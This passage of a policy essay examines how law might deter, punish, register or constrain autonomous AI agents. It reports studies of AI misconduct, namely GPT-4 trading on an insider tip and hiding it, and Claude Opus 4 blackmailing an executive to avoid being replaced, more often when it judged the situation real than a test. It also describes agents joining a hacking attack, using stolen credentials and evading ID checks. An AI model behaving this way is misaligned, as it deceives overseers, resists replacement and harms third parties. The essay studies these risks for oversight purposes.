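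All of these suits are civil, so none could send anyone to prison. California's anti-hacking statute also creates crimes, but a prosecutor would have to prove knowledge beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff only has to show that knowledge was more likely than not. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators want criminal liability. That could deter people who would treat a fine as a business expense, because shareholders ultimately pay a fine but an executive has to serve a prison sentence.

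### Slow cases and fast models

LASST sued 78 days after the attack ended and California sued after 126 days, both quick by legal standards. In the same period, OpenAI paused training, rebuilt parts of its test environment, resumed training and cancelled the release of a model.

The judgments will take longer. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, and the case took six years to get through its first appeal. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later measurements suggest faster growth. Even at the older rate, the tasks OpenAI's test agents could handle would become about eleven times as long in the two years after California sued the company. A judge might then be deciding whether OpenAI's monitoring was adequate for models it no longer used.

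Delay is less of a problem for the penalties than for the orders. A company that expects to pay $5 billion in six years has a reason to be careful now, if it expects to still be in business and able to pay. An order to change testing has no effect until a judge issues it. To avoid this delay, a judge can grant a temporary injunction within weeks if the plaintiff seems likely to win and would otherwise suffer serious harm. But the judge would have to decide with much less evidence, and a mistaken order could hold up useful research.

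### Warnings about liability

In September 2026, Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Lawyers tend to include every conceivable risk in such warnings, partly because investors can sue a company that concealed one. The warning is therefore better evidence that the law is unsettled than that Anthropic expects to lose a case.

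Uncertainty about liability can affect a company before any court rules, as it did when Character.AI looked for a buyer. Investors in a larger developer might similarly demand better safeguards or a lower share price. If one of Anthropic's agents attacked a stranger's computers next year, the victim's lawyer could also quote Anthropic's own warning of the danger to show that the company had foreseen it.

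## Whether an AI system itself can be held to law

The lawsuits over the July breach have a solvent defendant that can switch its models off. Suppose instead that the agent that deleted the dental practice's records ran on a model from a bankrupt company. Someone downloaded the weights, started the agent on rented computers and disappeared. The agent pays its hosting bill from $40,000 in cryptocurrency it earned by writing software, and it has started 1,000 copies of itself. The practice has lost $60,000 and has no person or company to sue.

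A court might try to punish an AI agent that breaks the law. Developers might build agents that refuse to break it. Or banks, websites and hosting companies might insist on knowing which agent they are dealing with, and turn away any that nobody vouches for.

### Which copy did it

Before a court can punish an AI agent, it has to decide what the offender is. It could choose the copy that committed the offense, the model's weights, or all the copies that share a wallet. In the Hugging Face breach, some agents joined the attack and others refused. Holding the underlying model responsible would have punished the agents that refused along with those that attacked. A court that held each agent responsible separately would have had none left to punish, because the agents stopped running when OpenAI ended the test.

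Treating all the copies that share a wallet as one defendant is closer to how the law treats a company, which is responsible for what any of its branches does. But the copies could get around this rule by opening 1,000 separate wallets the day before the break-in.

### What a punishment would take away

A fine matters to the agent only to the extent that its goal requires money. Collecting the fine may also be difficult. If an exchange holds the agent's cryptocurrency, a court can order the exchange to freeze it, but if the agent holds the private keys itself, someone has to obtain them to collect the fine.

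Prison deters people because they have one life and lose years of it. A court could confine an AI agent by cutting it off from the internet, but this would barely set back the agent's goal if 999 other copies kept working toward it. Disconnecting the guilty copy would still protect the public from that copy.

Deletion has the same weakness. Suppose the break-in was worth $2,000 to the copies' shared goal, and a court catches the guilty copy half the time. By Becker's condition, the punishment has to cost the group more than $4,000. If a replacement copy costs $50 to start, the court would have to delete more than 80 copies. Nearly all of them would have had nothing to do with the break-in, and some might be doing useful work for a hospital.

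Taking away computing power is more promising, because an agent can do nothing without it. A court could order the hosting company to close the account. But $40,000 buys a lot of hosting in another country, so the order would work only if most hosting companies obeyed similar orders and could recognise the agent when it came back under another name.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) mentions proposals to try robots as criminals and punish them by reprogramming or, in extreme cases, destroying them. The threat of reprogramming could deter an agent that wanted to keep its current goal, but a court can reprogram only the copies it can find.

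Some evidence suggests that the threat of being caught affects what a model does. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader at an invented company. Its manager told it that the company was doing badly, its searches for good trades failed, and a colleague then gave it a secret tip about a merger. The scenario made clear that management disapproved of insider trading, but GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of runs and usually hid the reason from its manager. It traded on the tip less often when it was told the risk of getting caught was higher.

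That is the pattern Becker would expect, though GPT-4 may only have been imitating how people in its training data weigh such risks. The threat was also in its prompt when it decided. A burglar remembers being punished, but a copy of an agent started next week would have no record that a court had deleted an earlier copy unless somebody included this in its instructions or training. Anyone able to do that could train it not to break into servers, which would be simpler than punishing it.

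### Property and the liability shield

Salib and Goldstein, who want AIs to have property so that they have a reason to keep the peace, also point out that a court can't fine an AI that owns nothing. But in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people would use artificial legal persons to escape their own liability. That year, the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman illustrates this risk with a self-driving car. If the car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell a crash victim to seek damages from the car, which owns nothing.

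People have used legal persons in this way before. The International Tin Council, which governments set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the council's creditors could not sue its member governments, because the council was a separate legal person.

The two warnings are compatible if the victim can claim the AI's money as well as damages from the companies involved. Suppose that in the dental case the wholesaler and the developer are still in business, and the agent has $5,000 of its own. If the agent is the only defendant, the practice recovers $5,000 of its $60,000. If the practice can take the $5,000 first and claim the other $55,000 from whichever company was at fault, neither company gains by shifting blame to the agent.

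Even an agent with no owner could shield someone from liability. If the law stopped holding people liable once their agent became independent, they would have a reason to abandon it. A user who wanted something illegal done could give an agent $40,000, describe the result he wanted and walk away. He would have to remain liable for what he started, even though the police might never find him.

Joel Leibo and colleagues propose a compromise in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately to solve particular problems. An AI agent could have enough legal identity for a victim to sue it and seize its assets, without also having the right to vote or to exist. Nobody would first have to settle whether it was conscious.

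Admiralty courts already do something similar with ships. A creditor can have a ship arrested in port even if its owner is abroad, and the owner usually pays to get it back. This works because the ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time. Seizing a computer that holds a copy of a model would put little pressure on anyone if 999 other copies were running elsewhere.

Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none should for now. He would rather they make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight, and require companies to set money aside for possible harm.

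### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Building AI agents to obey the law would avoid many of these difficulties, because it does not depend on catching them after they break it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose making AI agents "legal actors", which means giving them legal duties of their own, without also giving them rights. Young children are nearly the opposite, with rights but few duties. They argue that if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable for the law to require it to do so.

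An agent built this way would work loyally for its user but refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that helps its user and the risk is worth taking. Both kinds of agent would probably have customers. A henchman would still obey many laws, just as a careful drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being caught.

The proposal extends a rule that already applies to human agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that agency law assumes employees have their own duty to obey the law, so that an employer cannot profit by passing harm on to outsiders. Giving software the same duty would also help the dental practice, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by the agent, and software with legal duties could commit one.

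But a legal wrong often requires a state of mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an AI agent cannot have criminal intent under current law. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may consist largely of a plan or tendency to act towards some end, which software can have whether or not it feels anything. In the dental case, a court could check the agent's logs for signs that it had planned to use the leaked password.

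They think the case for agents that obey the law is strongest in government, where officials often have immunity from lawsuits. Soviet troops refused an illegal order in August 1991, but a government staffed by AI henchmen would have nobody to refuse one. They would therefore require an agent to pass a test of whether it obeys the law before it could take a sensitive government job. They are less sure what to require of private companies.

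Like Hanson, O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to values, in their case because law is more legitimate than rules a company writes for itself. Voters have at least some say over the criminal code. In early 2024, critics accused Google of building its employees' politics into Gemini after it drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw white couples while drawing couples of other races.

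*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider research on this idea. Besides training systems to obey particular laws, researchers want to teach them how judges interpret unclear rules, and to borrow legal arrangements such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. Developers could add legal material to the training data, write compliance into the system's instructions, or filter out illegal requests and actions. They would also have to decide whose law applies, since the dental agent might have a developer in California, a user in Germany and a server in Singapore.

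### How current models behave

Kolt and colleagues write that developers do not generally design current systems to comply with the law, although OpenAI's published rules for its models do require compliance. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, in which the model refused between 85% and 99% of requests that broke the company's rules and between 15% and 29% of acceptable ones. Even at 99%, a model that received 10,000 forbidden requests a day would carry out 100 of them. The tests also used requests typed by a user, so they show little about what an agent does when breaking the law is the easiest way to finish its task.

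In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which Anthropic published, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models control of an invented company's email. A model would learn from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to protect itself, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

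Another result is more worrying for anyone who wants to certify agents as law-abiding. When Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. An examiner who saw only the second group would have underestimated the blackmail rate in the first by a factor of more than eight.

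Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the agents in the July 2026 breach were recent. The one that went back to the attack at the word "GO" apparently understood the rule well enough, but it needed little encouragement to break it.

### Where obedience to law is not enough

Even an agent that always tried to obey the law would sometimes not know what the law required. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could predict what a court would decide, as American federal judges already do when a case depends on a question of state law that the state's courts have not settled. When predicting, the agent would have to ignore factors such as its own ability to bribe the judge, hide the evidence or talk the president into a pardon.

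An AI system would also have to decide how much legal risk to take. Suppose it goes ahead whenever it thinks an action is less than 5% likely to be illegal. If it takes 10,000 actions that each carry a 4% chance, it will break the law about 400 times. If it refuses everything doubtful, it will be useless for much ordinary business. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some unlawful acts may have to be allowed, and they care much more about preventing murder than jaywalking.

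An AI agent could do harm without breaking the law, for example by buying the only pharmacy in a remote town and closing it, or by using honest but relentless advertising to persuade people to spend their savings. Kolt and colleagues therefore describe obedience to law as a minimum that other safety work must build on. They also warn that requiring AI to always obey the law can be too strict, since courts sometimes excuse people who break a law to prevent something worse, and civil disobedience has helped repeal unjust laws.

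Whoever controls capable AI may also be able to change the law. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts for their own purposes and also help write, interpret and enforce the law, including the rules that bind them. For example, an agent limited to spending $1 million on lobbying could lawfully use that money to lobby for a higher limit.

People could exploit this weakness even if the AI never disobeyed. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. An honest lawyer could have argued that the act was invalid, because the government had arrested some opposition deputies and intimidated others before the vote. But German courts accepted it, so an agent that followed the courts would have enforced whatever the cabinet decreed.

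A single judge could have an enormous effect if millions of AI agents followed her reading of a statute. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. They leave open what an agent in the executive branch should do when the president issues an interpretation of the law that conflicts with the agent's own.

The main objection for superintelligence is that the proposal requires the control over an AI's behavior that it is supposed to provide. Nobody knows how to make an advanced AI reliably pursue any goal its developer chooses, and obeying the law is one such goal. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that agents may break the law even if their developers and users want them to obey it. One argument in the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post on the idea, is that an AI that followed human preferences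 would obey any law that is plainly good in every situation anyway.

That argument doesn't account for users who want to commit crimes. An agent that does what its user wants would help the user rob someone unless it also had a separate commitment to the law. So the proposal could do a lot of good with agents that developers can already steer fairly well. It offers much less protection against a system that has acquired goals nobody chose, because a developer who could train that system to respect the law could probably also have trained it not to have those goals.

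### Agents that have to identify themselves

Registration works even if an AI agent isn't disposed to obey the law, as long as it needs something from people who check its registration. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, down to a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the agent could look up its safety certificates, its record of past incidents, or whom to contact to shut it down. The ID would also give courts a workable way to identify which copy of a system took a particular action.

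The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two colleagues called in 2023 for a national registry of large AI models. Kolt and colleagues compare such schemes to company registration. If the site where MJ Rathbun submitted its code had accepted only registered agents, Shambaugh could have asked a court for the operator's name. O'Keefe and colleagues add that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent whose ID did not show it had passed a test of whether it obeys the law.

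Losing an ID could then be a serious punishment. If an agent earns $200 a day on sites that require an ID, a year's suspension costs it $73,000. But if it can buy a new ID for $10, it loses only $10. An ID therefore has to be expensive, or tied to something the agent cannot easily replace, such as a person who has vouched for it.

A registry could make IDs expensive by requiring a bond, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it causes harm. A $60,000 bond would have covered the dental practice's whole loss. If each of the 1,000 copies needed its own bond, somebody would have to deposit $60 million, which at 5% interest costs $3 million a year, or $3,000 per copy. If all the copies shared one bond, it would cost almost nothing per copy but run out after the first victim. An insurer could cover the group for a price in between, though a single fault could affect every copy at once.

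An agent could get around these checks by stealing an ID, just as OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials at Hugging Face. It could also pay a person to act for it. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for errands, such as bringing a cold Pepsi to one agent's user outside a club in Barcelona. An unregistered agent could as easily hire someone to open a bank account, and that person might not know the account was meant for a crime. Banks already check for people who open accounts for criminals, but they miss many.

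An ID requirement binds only agents that need access to something people control. An agent that sells software needs customers and a way to receive money, but one that only runs on computers it has already taken over needs neither. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest reaching such agents through the hardware, with chips that run only agents that have a certificate. This would cover much more, since every agent needs chips, but it would not affect chips already in use or any that AI systems made for themselves.

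### What happens as systems grow stronger

Punishment would probably fail first. It is already weak against a system that can copy itself and hide its money, which doesn't require superintelligence. Researchers could test whether fines deter AI agents by letting a group of them earn money in a simulated market, fining one for theft and telling the others. If the others then stole less, the fine would have some deterrent effect. If they moved their money out of reach and stole as much as before, courts would do better to focus on closing accounts and warning hosting companies.

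Registration would last as long as AI systems depended on banks, customers and data centres that people run. A superintelligence with its own power stations and chip factories would have no reason to register. AI systems' dependence on people can also be tested, by comparing what agents earn with and without IDs in a realistic test market. If agents without IDs can earn 20% as much as registered ones, losing an ID costs an agent 80% of its income. If a later generation can earn 90% as much without one, the loss is only 10%, and the registry mostly lists agents that were willing to sign up.

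Training an agent to obey the law is the only one of these approaches that does not require people to stay stronger than the system. But as systems improve, it becomes harder to verify that the training has worked. The obvious test is to offer an agent the same illegal opportunity twice, once when it is sure to be caught and once when it seems certain to get away with it. An agent that respects the law should refuse both times, while a henchman would probably accept the second offer unless it realised that this was also a test.

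A smaller gap between the two results would therefore be reassuring only if agents were not also getting better at spotting tests. Random audits of agents' real jobs would be more convincing, because a henchman that expected every job to be a test would always have to behave well. But auditors could compare its conduct only in situations that had already come up, and those would not include one in which a weaker system could overpower its auditors.
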